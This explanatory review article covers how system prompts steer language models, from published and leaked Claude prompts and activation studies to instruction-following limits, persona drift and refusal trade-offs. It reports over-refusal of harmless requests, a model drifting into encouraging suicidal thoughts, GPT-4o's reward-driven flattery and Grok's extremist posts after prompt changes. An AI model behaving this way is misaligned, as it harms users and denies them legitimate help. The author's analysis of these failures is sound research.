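Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), dated 9 November, is a production prompt for the company's chat apps. Little of it describes a role for the model, presumably because training has already given Claude its character. Much of it supplies facts that the weights lack. It lists the current models and products, and explains that in June 2026, after the end of Claude's training data, Anthropic suspended access to two models because of US export controls. It also gives a working eating disorder helpline to replace one that has closed.

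Other parts of the prompt forbid helping with weapons or malicious code and discuss child safety at length. For a child's medicine, Claude should report what the product's label says and never give a dose from memory. Claude should also ask at most one question per reply and avoid the word "genuinely".

Companies can change such rules within days. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, compared the prompts for two successive Claude models and found a new section against reproducing lyrics, which appeared within days of the news that two music publishers were suing Anthropic. He also found the current date a few lines from the end, where it doesn't disturb the caching of the text before it.

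The published text is only part of what the model receives. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company publishes one version, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off, and other chats use versions it doesn't publish. Leaked copies suggest what is missing. Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026), in *Configuration, Not Conscience*, compared five published Claude prompts with leaked prompts for the same models:

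| | Published | Leaked |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 3,080 | 20,215 |
| Share on tools and how to call them | 17.1% | 57.2% |
| Share on safety | 34.5% | 8.9% |

Nobody can confirm that a leaked prompt is complete or accurate. But in four of the five pairs, at least three quarters of the published text appears word for word in the leaked prompt, so the leaks are unlikely to be entirely made up.

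Patsakis and colleagues classified the text of 407 prompts, most of them leaked, from 62 companies. About 58% of the words concerned tools, 12% formatting, 5% safety and 3% the model's identity. These shares are rough, because the classifier was right in 35 of 48 sample passages. Although identity takes up few words, most prompts include it. *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?* (Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad, 2026) cites an analysis of 1,309 system prompts in which more than 90% contained a role or identity.

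A small shop is unlikely to write a system prompt thousands of words long. *When AI Meets the Web* (2025) examined the prompts of website chatbots built with one popular plugin. In 76% of them, the owner had kept over 80% of a template from the plugin's maker, and 31% were exact copies. The Decoder reported that Anthropic, a much larger company, had cut the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming tool, by 80% for the Fable 5 generation. Tariq Shihipar of Anthropic said that examples tended to constrain these models. This suggests that longer prompts are not always better, though he gave no measurements.

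### How many layers a prompt alters

A system prompt might change a model's processing throughout, or only adjust a few word choices at the end, and its effect on the output doesn't show which. Usama and Chang (2026), in *The System Prompt Illusion*, tried to distinguish these possibilities in 17 instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights. They wrote 20 short system prompts, four in each of five categories, and ran 100 general queries with each prompt and again with no system prompt, for a total of 2,100 runs per model.

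In each run they recorded the activations, the numbers that each layer computes for each token. For a given query and layer, let $X$ be a table of the activations without a system prompt, with one row per token, and $Y$ the same table with the prompt. They subtract from each column its own average and compute centered kernel alignment, or CKA:

$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top} X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top} X \rVert_F \,\lVert Y^{\top} Y \rVert_F}$$

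The symbol $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ stands for the square root of the sum of all squared entries. CKA compares how the tokens relate to one another in the two tables, on a scale from 0 to 1. If tokens that were close together without the prompt are still close together with it, CKA is near 1.

Usama and Chang count a layer as altered if its CKA, averaged over the queries, is below 0.95. Two halves of the data under the same prompt averaged 0.997, so noise alone would rarely cross that line. The penetration of a prompt is the share of the model's $L$ layers that it alters:

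$$\text{Pen}(s) = \frac{1}{L}\,\big|\{\, \ell : \text{CKA}_\ell(s) < 0.95 \,\}\big|$$

The averages below cover the 14 models with up to 14 billion weights:

| Category | One of its four prompts, in short | Layers altered |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | A Shakespearean actor who answers in verse | 50.3% |
| Format | Exactly three sentences | 44.5% |
| Domain | A doctor specialising in cardiology | 26.2% |
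| Safety | Never give harmful or illegal information | 7.3% |
| Near-empty | "You are an AI." | 4.9% |

The difference between safety and near-empty prompts was not statistically significant. Prompt length doesn't explain the ranking, since the safety prompts were slightly longer than the persona prompts. The gap between persona and safety prompts also appeared in the largest models. In Llama 3.1 70B, persona prompts altered 81.5% of the layers and safety prompts altered 9.1%. In Qwen 2.5 72B, the figures were 33.0% and 5.1%.

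The persona result is weaker evidence about roles than its label suggests. Two of the four persona prompts also set the form of the answer, one requiring verse and the other only code, and those two altered the most layers. The study classes the doctor, lawyer, physics professor and chef prompts as domain prompts, which altered about half as many layers on average. "You are a customer service assistant" is closer to the domain prompts. The persona category may largely measure how far the style of the answer has to depart from the model's usual style.

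Usama and Chang checked that the altered layers matter by running models with a system prompt and replacing the activations in the five most altered layers with those from the run without it. They then did the same with the five least altered layers. The first replacement changed the output more in 16 of the 17 models. The test used ten coding queries per model and measured what share of the output looked like code, so it is good evidence about instructions on form but gives no evidence about refusals.

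Usama and Chang trained a simple classifier to identify a prompt's category from the change in activations. It was right 97.8% of the time on average, compared with 21% by chance. It did well at every layer, so the information that a safety prompt is present reaches the whole model. They conclude that the model detects such prompts but that the prompts don't deeply affect its behavior, and that this explains why attackers get past them so often.

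### Safety prompts when there is something to refuse

That conclusion goes further than the experiment supports. The 100 queries asked for facts, reasoning and creative writing. A safety prompt that forbids illegal information should not change how the model processes or answers a question about history. A persona or format applies to every query, so the comparison favours those prompts.

The same problem affects one of the study's more striking results. One of the four safety prompts was permissive and told the model that it had no restrictions. Across layers, its CKA values had a correlation of 0.997 with those of the restrictive prompts, so the two kinds of prompt altered the same layers to a similar relative degree. Their effects could still have differed, because CKA doesn't measure the direction of a change, and two opposite changes can have similar values.

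CKA also cannot detect a system prompt's effect if the prompt adds the same vector $v$ to the activations of every token in a query. Each column of $Y$ then differs from the matching column of $X$ by a constant. Subtracting the column averages removes this constant, so CKA is exactly 1 however large $v$ is. The classifier could still detect such a shift because it worked on the differences themselves.

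There is some evidence that safety prompts act roughly this way. In *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024) gave eight chat models with about 7 billion weights 100 harmful questions and 100 harmless ones that used the same verbs, such as how to dispose of evidence and how to dispose of recyclable materials. They recorded the last layer's activations at the final token of the input. These activations already made harmful and harmless questions easy to tell apart without a safety prompt. Adding one barely increased the separation, but it moved the activations for both kinds of question in a similar direction, towards the region where the models refuse.

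Those shifts went with large changes in behaviour. The table shows results for five of the models with the official safety prompt of Meta's Llama 2:

| Model | Harmful answered, no prompt | Harmful answered, with prompt | Harmless refused, no prompt | Harmless refused, with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenChat 3.5 (1210) | 58% | 3% | 0% | 1% |
| Orca 2 | 54% | 2% | 0% | 4% |
| Mistral Instruct 0.1 | 65% | 20% | 0% | 5% |
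| Vicuna 1.5 | 21% | 5% | 1% | 8% |
| Llama 2 Chat | 0% | 0% | 4% | 21% |

Safety prompts can therefore have a strong effect on models that would otherwise give harmful answers, but they are crude. Llama 2 Chat already gave no harmful answers without the prompt, so adding it only made the model refuse more harmless questions. The wording also mattered, as Mistral still answered 55% of the harmful questions when given a shortened version of the same prompt.

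Zheng and colleagues then turned the prompt into a soft prompt and trained it to push harmful questions towards refusal and harmless ones away from it. A change along very few directions was enough to cut the share of harmful requests answered on AdvBench, a separate dataset, from 10.3% with the original prompt to 1.4%.

More recently, in June 2026, Anthropic reported that updates to its chat site's system prompt had largely dealt with child-safety problems in its new models. The company preferred not to rely on the prompt permanently and was working on fixes in training for later models.

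None of this shows that safety prompts hold up against a determined attacker. Usama and Chang may be right that a narrow change is easier to get around, but they ran no attacks, and Zheng and colleagues looked only at the last layer, so neither study links the depth of a change to how well it resists attack. Both studies also used models that are now old, in Usama and Chang's case from families such as Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2. Usama and Chang's prompts were one or two sentences long.

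The models' templates add further uncertainty. The Gemma template has no system role, so the prompts must have reached the three Gemma models some other way. The Qwen 2.5 template inserts a line about the model's identity when the developer supplies no system message. If the baseline included that line, the study compared two prompts in its six Qwen models rather than a prompt with no prompt, which might partly explain their low figures.

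### A role as a direction

Sampedro Mazon and colleagues looked for particular roles in Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They assigned each model six occupations in turn, including a cashier, a corporate lawyer and a professor of corporate law. Every role answered the same 90 questions, 15 from its own field and 75 from the fields of the others. For a role $r$, question $i$ and layer $\ell$, they subtracted the activations under the model's default prompt from those under the role prompt:

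$$\tilde{h}_{r,i,\ell} = h_{r,i,\ell} - h_{\text{default},i,\ell}$$

They averaged these differences over the questions, giving more weight to answers that fitted the role better. The result is a role vector, a direction that represents what the role prompt changes. They extracted each vector 30 times, and every extraction was closer to its own role's average than to any other role's, even for similar roles such as the lawyer and the law professor.

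Roles showed up in the activations even when they were barely visible in the text. A lawyer's answer to a question about sport may not sound like a lawyer's, and a judging model seldom rated such answers as fully in role. Yet the vectors from questions outside a role's field still pointed to the right role, except for the cashier in Llama. Both this study and Usama and Chang's work with a classifier found that a model can carry information about its prompt at a point where its output gives little sign of it.

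The researchers then removed the role prompt and added the role vector to the activations at every token the model generated. In Qwen, the share of answers fully in role rose from 9.3% to 32.0%, about the same as with the role prompt. On questions from the role's own field, the prompt still did much better than the vector, at 80.0% against 55.6%. The role weakened over a long conversation whether it came from a prompt or a vector.

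This experiment also shows that a change CKA doesn't detect can still affect a model's behavior. The same vector was added at every generated token, so CKA over those tokens would have stayed at 1 at the layer where it was added. Yet the vector more than tripled the share of answers in role.

In Llama the vectors were just as stable, but adding them hardly worked. The best setting gained 7 points, and the role prompt stayed about 20 points ahead. In the layer study, prompts altered far more layers in Llama-type models than in Qwen, so a vector added at a single layer may reproduce only a small part of a prompt's effect in Llama. This would reconcile the two seemingly contradictory results, but nobody has tested it. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues also note that other researchers have steered the same Llama model with a different method.

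### Wording and behaviour

In *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) counted changed answers instead of examining activations. They gave three models pairs of sentences and asked whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. One version of the instructions was neutral, and the others drew attention to support, to contradiction or to missing information.

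The answers tended to move towards whatever the instructions emphasised. When the instructions stressed contradiction, Mistral 7B found 45.2% of the real contradictions, up from 18.7%, and its overall accuracy rose from 62.4% to 71.0%. When they stressed missing information, Qwen3 4B became more likely to answer "neither" and its accuracy fell from 85.8% to 75.4%. Instructions about how to organise a multi-step question had much weaker effects. As in the layer study, the effect depended on both the kind of instruction and the model.

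The two studies disagree about which models respond most. Usama and Chang report that models with more altered layers also gave more varied answers across prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.76. But of Kim and colleagues' three models, SmolLM2 1.7B responded most, although prompts had altered just 4.2% of its layers. Its answers changed with the instructions for 57% of the sentence pairs, compared with 35% for Mistral, in which prompts had altered half the layers. Some of this change probably occurred because SmolLM2 is a weak model with unstable answers. It got fewer than half the pairs right under neutral instructions. Even in Usama and Chang's data, its answers under different prompts shared only about half their wording. A developer will learn more about how strongly a model responds to a system prompt by comparing its answers than by counting altered layers.

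## Where steering by prompt alone falls short

Comparing answers also shows where system prompts fail. A model may overlook a clear instruction among many others, follow an instruction at first and then stop, or follow one phrasing of an instruction and ignore another. Some instructions require something the model cannot do. Developers need to know which of these problems they have, because rewriting the prompt solves only some of them.

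### Too many rules at once

In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) tested how well models follow instructions as the number of instructions grows. They asked 20 models to write a business report that included every word on a list, and lengthened the list from 10 words to 500. At 500, even the best model included only 68% of them. *Instruction Capacity*, a survey of such tests by Kutomanov (2026), adds that when models failed, they mostly left words out, and that with 150 to 200 words on the list, they missed later words noticeably more often than earlier ones.

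Those limits are already out of date. Arize, which sells monitoring software for AI systems, repeated the test in May 2026. According to its *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*, three of the original models performed much as before, but newer ones included all 500 words, so Arize had to write a longer list. GPT-5.5 included 99% of the words on lists of up to 5,000, apart from one dip. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to drop words at around 750 and left out nearly half the words on a list of 2,000. Other failures had little to do with forgetting. Claude Opus 4.7 refused some lists, apparently because a safety filter reacted to combinations of words, and on the longest lists Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used up its output allowance on reasoning and wrote no report.

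Including a word is an easy rule to follow, and system prompts contain harder ones. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, gave five models between 10 and 160 rules for a short essay. Five of the rules set the length, the number of paragraphs, the first word and the closing sentence, and banned exclamation marks. The others required or banned particular words. A program checked every rule. The table shows the percentage of essays that broke none:

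| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8 | 75.0 | 23.8 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9 | 82.5 | 31.2 | 1.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0 | 59.4 | 11.9 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5 | 45.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8 | 35.0 | 9.4 | 0.6 |

This result seems incompatible with Arize's because the two tests count different things. Eliav's test fails an essay that keeps 79 of 80 rules, and it would also fail a report with 99% of 5,000 required words, since 50 are still missing.

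The drop in scores shows that each rule becomes harder to keep as more are added. If a model kept every rule with the same probability $p$, independently of the rest, it would keep all $N$ with probability $p^N$. Sonnet 5's 93.8% at ten rules implies a $p$ of about 0.994, which predicts that 60% of its essays would be perfect at 80 rules, but none were. This may be partly because a short essay has limited room for dozens of required words.

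To keep rules from interfering with each other, Kutomanov gave GPT-4o mini meaningless text and rules that each replaced one word with another. The model still made more mistakes as the list grew. It could handle about 37 rules while getting 95% of the replacements right, but only 18 or 19 when the text contained as many words to replace as possible. GPT-4o mini is an old model, so the exact numbers matter less than the finding that the amount of work alone lowered its accuracy.

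Models can also fail to follow prompts with far fewer rules. *AGENTIF* (2025) tested prompts from real applications where models use tools. The prompts averaged 1,723 words and about twelve constraints, and Kutomanov reports that the best model satisfied every constraint in fewer than 30% of cases. Models had the most trouble with conditional rules and tool descriptions. *AGENTIF* recommends splitting such a job into smaller ones with shorter prompts.

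### Rules that fade during a conversation

The shop's program sends the system prompt with every request, so the rules are still in the input at the fiftieth message. Even so, models become less likely to follow a rule as a conversation grows. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves et al., 2026) tested this in 1,400 conversations of 50 turns, using constraints that real users had set, such as a word limit or a ban on pronouns. A simulated user stated one constraint in the first turn and then asked about everyday matters. Between the first turn and the last, compliance fell by an average of 26% across eleven models, and by up to 12% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the best of the eleven.

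Compliance dropped by an average of 38% when all three constraints were present from the start, and by 63% when the user added them one at a time. The second figure also reflects the move from one constraint to three. Replacing a constraint with a new one brought compliance back to its original level, but it then usually fell faster than before.

These constraints came from the user's messages, and models might follow a rule in a system prompt for longer. The software also cut off the oldest text when a conversation exceeded a model's context limit, so some models may no longer have had access to the constraint. That can't be the whole explanation, because *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026) reports that models broke constraints they could still repeat when asked.

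Reminders help models follow instructions in long conversations. Kutomanov's survey describes a 2024 test in which requirements accumulated over up to 20 turns. Repeating all of them at the end of the input raised the share that models fulfilled by 22 percentage points on average. A developer can have the program add the most important rules to each new message, though this uses more input tokens.

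### The same rule in other words

In *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) wrote the checkable constraints from the IFEval test into system prompts in five ways with the same meaning. Qwen 2.5 7B scored 63.8% when the constraints were in a list and 56.8% when they were in full sentences. This seven-point difference is larger than many of the improvements developers report for new training methods.

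Larger and newer models are also sensitive to wording. In a test that Kutomanov summarises, a model got credit for a task only if it succeeded on several close variants, including paraphrases and versions with distracting text added. GPT-5, the steadiest model tested, lost 18.3% of its ordinary score, and the worst model lost 61.8%. Some loss is inevitable under this rule, because a model that randomly fails one variant in twenty will often fail at least one of the set.

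The way layout affects one model may not predict how it affects another. At 80 rules, Eliav found that four of the five models followed roughly the same share of rules whether the list was plain text, prose or a table. Gemini 3.5 Flash's share was 11 percentage points lower with prose than with plain text, and 15 points lower with a table. Many of its failed answers contained no essay, only the end of what looked like an internal check of the rules. With 160 rules, moving them from the system prompt to the user's message also raised the share that Claude Haiku followed by 6.6 points and lowered Gemini Flash's by 8.7.

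Making a system prompt more specific doesn't reliably improve the output. Cheng and Mastropaolo (2026), in *An Empirical Study on the Effects of System Prompts in Instruction-Tuned Models*, tested five system prompts for writing code, each adding a rule to the one before. Across 360 combinations of model, prompt and settings, more specific prompts did not consistently improve the correctness of the programs, and the choice of prompt mattered more for Java than for Python. Developers therefore have to test a prompt on the model they will use, and test it again when the model changes.

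### Tasks beyond the model

Better wording doesn't help if the model lacks the skill. In *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, Farajidizaji and Raina (2026) gave five Qwen3.5 models short arithmetic problems with three wordings of the instruction. The smallest model, with 0.8 billion weights, solved 8.7% of one set on average, and the largest, with 27 billion, solved 97.0%. Both models got the same prompts, so wording doesn't explain the gap. However, the study tried only three wordings, all of which forbade any explanation, so the small model might have done better with another prompt, such as one that let it write out its steps.

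Mathematics can say something about all prompts at once, though only under narrow assumptions. Petrov, Torr and Bibi proved a limit of this kind in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (2023). It concerns a single attention layer, the part of a model that combines information from different tokens. For token $i$ of the user's message, the layer computes a score $s_{ij}$ for each message token $j$ it can draw on. It turns the scores into shares of attention $a_{ij}$, and uses these to average the vectors $v_j$ that the tokens supply:

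$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j$$

Now put a prompt in front of the message. Assume that the layer receives the same vectors for the message tokens as before, and gives them the same scores with one another. The prompt tokens then take some share $\lambda_i$ of the attention, and the message tokens divide the rest in the old proportions:

$$o_i' = \lambda_i \bar{v}_i + (1 - \lambda_i)\, o_i$$

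Here $\bar{v}_i$ is the average of the prompt tokens' vectors, weighted by the attention they receive. The prompt can add this vector to the output and shrink the rest, but it cannot change the ratio $a_{ij}/a_{ik}$. If token $i$ attends twice as much to one word of the message as to another without a prompt, it still does with any prompt, including a soft prompt. Fine-tuning can change the ratio because it changes the weights that produce the scores.

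The assumption that the vectors are unchanged holds only in the first layer of a full model. The prompt has altered the vectors that reach later layers, so it can change the ratios there. The theorem therefore doesn't show that prompting can't make a deep model do a particular task. But it helps explain why prompts can bring out skills the model learned in training, yet may fail to teach one that needs a new pattern of attention.

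Farajidizaji and Raina also found failures that had nothing to do with missing skill. They told the models to choose a wrong option in multiple-choice questions, to report the opposite of a text's sentiment, or to give twice the answer to a sum. They then looked only at questions that a model answered correctly under normal instructions, and counted how often it gave the normal answer anyway:

$$\text{failure rate} = P(\text{normal answer when told to deviate} \mid \text{correct under normal instructions})$$

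When told to choose a wrong option on reading-comprehension questions for middle-school pupils, the smallest model still chose the right one 95.7% of the time, compared with 4.2% for the largest. Choosing a wrong option takes no more knowledge than choosing the right one, so the instruction had failed to override a habit. Larger models generally reverted to the normal answer less often, but on one set of arithmetic problems, the 27-billion-parameter model did so more often than the 9-billion-parameter model.

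### The pull of the default assistant

Post-training gives a model the habits of a helpful, knowledgeable assistant, and a prompt that asks for a different character has to work against them. In an example from Dong and colleagues, a model playing a six-year-old is asked for the melting point of iron and replies that it is 1,538 degrees Celsius.

*The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) tracked sarcastic and cold personas over long conversations in three models, from Google, DeepSeek and OpenAI. Both personas drifted towards each model's default behaviour. The sarcastic one became less hostile, and the cold one became warmer and more human in manner.

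Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for this default character in the activations of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They wrote system prompts for 275 roles, including an editor, a jester, a ghost and a hive. Each role answered 240 questions under five different prompts, which made 1,200 answers per role. A judging model removed answers that were out of character, and the team averaged the activations over the rest to get a vector for each role. They then defined the assistant axis as the difference between the average activation of the default assistant and the average of the role vectors:

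$$a = \bar{h}_{\text{default}} - \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} \bar{h}_r$$

A model's position along $a$ measures how close its behavior is to its default. A separate analysis suggests that this axis is not arbitrary. When the team looked for the direction along which the roles differ most, without using labels for which answers came from the assistant, they found nearly the same line. Consultants and reviewers lay at one end, ghosts and bards at the other, and the default assistant was almost at the edge. The arrangement of roles was similar in all three models. This direction also appeared in the base version of Gemma, so post-training seems to have moved the model along a line that pretraining had already produced.

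Shifting the models' activations along the axis confirmed that it affects behaviour. A model prompted to be a lawyer normally introduced itself as an AI that could give legal information. After a small shift away from the assistant end, models more often claimed to be the character. A larger shift often produced a mystical, theatrical style, whatever the role.

The default character can also drift during a conversation. Coding and practical questions kept the models near the assistant end of the axis, but conversations with emotionally vulnerable users, or about the model's own nature, moved them away from it. In one test, Llama 3.3 70B drifted while talking to a simulated user in distress and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. Lu and colleagues prevented this with activation capping, which limits how far the activations can move along the axis. They report no loss of capability, and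 conclude that post-training only loosely ties a model to its assistant character.

It seems hard to reconcile a model's loose tie to its default character with its tendency to return to that character. One possible explanation is that the conversation causes both kinds of drift. Ordinary questions resemble those the assistant answered in training, so they draw a sarcastic persona back to the default, while an emotional exchange resembles other kinds of text and draws the assistant away from it. In both cases, recent messages would influence the model more than the instruction at the start. Nobody has tested this directly. Coding also may not always have the steadying effect that Lu and colleagues observed. Their conversations had at most 15 turns, whereas *ContextEcho* (2026) found drift, including longer output and broken formatting rules, in 23 models during programming sessions with thousands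 of steps.

### Turning up a system prompt

If a prompt moves the model in the right direction but not far enough, software can exaggerate the movement. Dong and colleagues published a way to do this in January 2026. At every step they run the model twice on the same conversation, once with the developer's system prompt and once with a default such as "You are a helpful assistant." Each run gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit, which a function called softmax converts into probabilities. With $z^{\text{sys}}$ for the scores under the developer's prompt and $z^{\text{def}}$ for those under the default, the method picks the next token from

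$$p_\alpha = \text{softmax}\big(z^{\text{sys}} + \alpha\,(z^{\text{sys}} - z^{\text{def}})\big)$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength, and at zero the method has no effect. In terms of probabilities, the formula amounts to

$$p_\alpha(w) \propto \frac{p_{\text{sys}}(w)^{1+\alpha}}{p_{\text{def}}(w)^{\alpha}}$$

Suppose the model playing a six-year-old can begin its answer with "It's", which leads to the correct temperature, or with "Um". These words have probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30 under the child prompt, and 0.98 and 0.02 under the default prompt. Ordinary decoding with the child prompt usually picks "It's". With $\alpha = 1$, the two words get weights of $0.70^2/0.98 = 0.5$ and $0.30^2/0.02 = 4.5$, which gives "Um" a probability of 90%. The child prompt had made "Um" fifteen times more likely than usual, and the method amplifies that change even though "It's" was still the more likely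 word.

These are the percentages for IFEval under its strict scoring:

| Model | Ordinary prompt | $\alpha = 1$ | $\alpha = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 63.8 | 65.0 | 60.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 66.9 | 68.0 | 61.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 68.3 | 70.4 | 65.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.8 | 80.3 | 76.7 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 78.9 | 81.5 | 73.9 |

Llama gained 8.5 points and the other four models between 1.1 and 2.5, for an average of 3.1. (Dong and colleagues give an average of 5.2 in their text, which doesn't match these scores.) At the higher strength, four of the five models did worse than with an ordinary prompt.

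The effect was much larger when the prompt went against the assistant's usual behavior. When prompted to answer as a student who is weak at mathematics, Qwen 2.5 14B still solved 91% of the problems. Its score fell to 31.5% at strength $\alpha = 1$ and 11% at $\alpha = 2$. The higher strength also lowered its score when it played a strong student, from 92.5% to 75.5%.

Refusing off-topic questions involved a similar trade-off. With an ordinary prompt restricting it to one subject, Llama 3.1 8B turned away 18% of off-topic questions. At $\alpha = 1$ it turned away 61%, but it accepted 73% of the questions it was supposed to answer, down from 99%. A more specific contrast worked better. When the team replaced the default prompt with one describing an assistant that answers everything regardless of its role, and set $\alpha$ to 3, Llama turned away 63% of off-topic questions and accepted 96%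 of the questions it was supposed to answer. It turned away fewer than 5% of off-topic questions disguised as relevant.

The method adds no information beyond what is in the prompts and doesn't change the weights. So where it works, the model must already have registered the instruction, but the instruction's effect on the probabilities was too small to change the words the model produced. This agrees with the earlier finding that a model can carry information about its role that barely shows in its text. But weak influence explains only part of the problem. Even at the best strength, the five models missed between 18% and 35% of the IFEval score, so most of their failures on ordinary formatting rules had some other cause.

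Running the model twice roughly doubles the computation, and the software needs the scores for the whole vocabulary, which companies that rent models often can't get. *DIAL* (2026) reduces the computation by training an adapter to imitate the exaggerated probabilities in a single run. On Gemma 2 9B, the adapter has 20.6 million weights, and the model keeps 96–99% of its normal speed. DIAL's strength scale is one higher than $\alpha$ in the table above, so an ordinary prompt is 1 instead of 0. Its developers stopped at 2, equivalent to $\alpha = 1$, because text became less coherent beyond that point. Most of the IFEval scores in the table also fell after $\alpha = 1$.

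### Refusing more without judging better

A developer who wants fewer harmful answers may tell the model to put safety first. If the model then refuses more harmful requests, it may have become better at recognising them, or it may be refusing more of everything. The developer cannot tell which from the number of harmful requests refused alone.

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separated them with two quantities from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty. Let $H$ be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and $F$ the share of harmless ones it refuses by mistake. The function $z$ converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. Then

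$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\big[z(H) + z(F)\big]$$

Discriminability, $d'$, is high when the model refuses harmful requests much more often than harmless ones. The criterion, $c$, describes its general reluctance to refuse, and a lower value means that it refuses more readily. Here is how three invented prompts would compare:

| Prompt | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | $d'$ | $c$ |
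|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| Stricter | 90% | 20% | 2.12 | −0.22 |
| Better at telling them apart | 90% | 4.3% | 3.00 | 0.22 |

The last two prompts stop the same number of harmful requests. Compared with before, the stricter one doubles the number of harmless users who get a refusal, while the other cuts it by more than half.

In a study published in November 2026, Gupta and Tanwisuth tested 13 models with 72 system prompts from eight families, which included telling the model to answer directly, refuse unsafe requests, ask when the intent is unclear or offer a safe alternative. The prompts mainly changed $c$, a model's overall tendency to answer rather than refuse, and had less effect on $d'$, its ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The average $c$ was 0.553 with prompts that favoured answering and 0.302 with those that favoured refusing,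 and every model showed a difference in the same direction. Prompt family accounted for 29% of the variation in $c$ that remained after allowing for the other factors, but for only 8% of the variation in $d'$. At a typical $d'$ of 2.4, switching from prompts that favour answering to those that favour refusing would raise refusals of harmful requests from 74% to 82%, and of harmless ones from 4% to 7%.

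More detailed prompts had the same kind of effect. The team compared vague prompts, explicit prompts, and explicit prompts that also covered what to do when in doubt. From the vaguest to the most detailed, $c$ fell from 0.506 to 0.363, while $d'$ stayed between 2.35 and 2.41. The choice of model, however, greatly affected $d'$. The prompts' effect agrees with what Zheng and colleagues saw inside older models, where a safety prompt moved harmful and harmless questions in a similar direction.

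The measure leaves out some useful behaviour, because it counts asking what the user intends, or offering a safe alternative, as a failure to refuse a harmful request. Prompts did influence such responses, with models asking questions 47.4% of the time when the prompt asked for clarification and 32.3% of the time otherwise. A language model labelled the responses and agreed with a human rater on only 69% of a small sample. Because of the cost, the newest models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, answered only 28 to 30 requests each, so the result is much firmer for the ten open models, which answered 850.

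Developers still benefit from adjusting $c$, because a children's tutor and a tool for security researchers should not refuse equally often. Reducing both kinds of mistake at once generally takes a different model or more training.

### Prompt changes in products

Companies also use system prompts for urgent repairs, as OpenAI did in April 2025. An update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI traced this partly to a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the effect of the reward that limited flattery. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April. Late on 27 April, it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly, and the next day it began restoring the previous model, a process that took about 24 hours. OpenAI said the prompt change dealt with much of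 the problem but gave no measurements. Its decision to restore the old model suggests that it did not think a prompt could reliably suppress a tendency that training had just strengthened.

A prompt can also affect a model's replies too strongly, as happened with Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions on the social network X. xAI said that someone had changed the bot's prompt without authorisation to dictate its response on a political topic, and the company then began publishing Grok's system prompts. In July, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. xAI blamed an update, separate from the language model itself, that had brought old instructions back into use for 16 hours. One instruction was not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Another was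 to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering, so its reply to an extremist post could also be extremist.

Each of those lines might have seemed harmless beforehand. xAI identified them as the cause by experimenting with the instructions afterwards. In both companies' cases, it was hard to predict how much a few sentences would change a model's behaviour across millions of conversations.

### How prompting compares with the alternatives

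Despite these limits, prompting can work better than other light methods. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of making two sizes of Gemma 2 bring a given concept into their answers. Judges considered whether the concept was present, whether the text was fluent and whether it still answered the request. Prompting beat every other method tested, including fine-tuning and several techniques that change activations directly. The activation methods had looked promising partly because earlier studies seldom compared them with a simple prompt.

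Later work has narrowed the gap in places. For instance, the role vectors of Sampedro Mazon and colleagues matched a role prompt overall in one of their two models. *DIAL* reports a better balance between expressing a concept and staying fluent than existing methods, and better compliance with checkable rules when its adapter is used with a prompt. The most successful alternatives thus tend to strengthen a prompt or start from one.

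*AxBench* tested whether a model can express a concept in one answer, which gives little evidence about whether it can follow eighty rules or keep one rule for fifty turns. Even if prompting is the best lightweight method, a developer may need something else for those jobs, such as a program that checks the output, a reminder in each message, or training.

### Prompts as a means of governance

Governments have begun to treat system prompts as something they can inspect, since anyone can read them. Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026), in *Prompt Governance?*, reviewed 287 research papers on what these prompts can achieve, along with eight policy documents. For nearly every goal, including safety, accuracy and consistency, some papers reported that prompts help, while others reported that they have little effect or make things worse.

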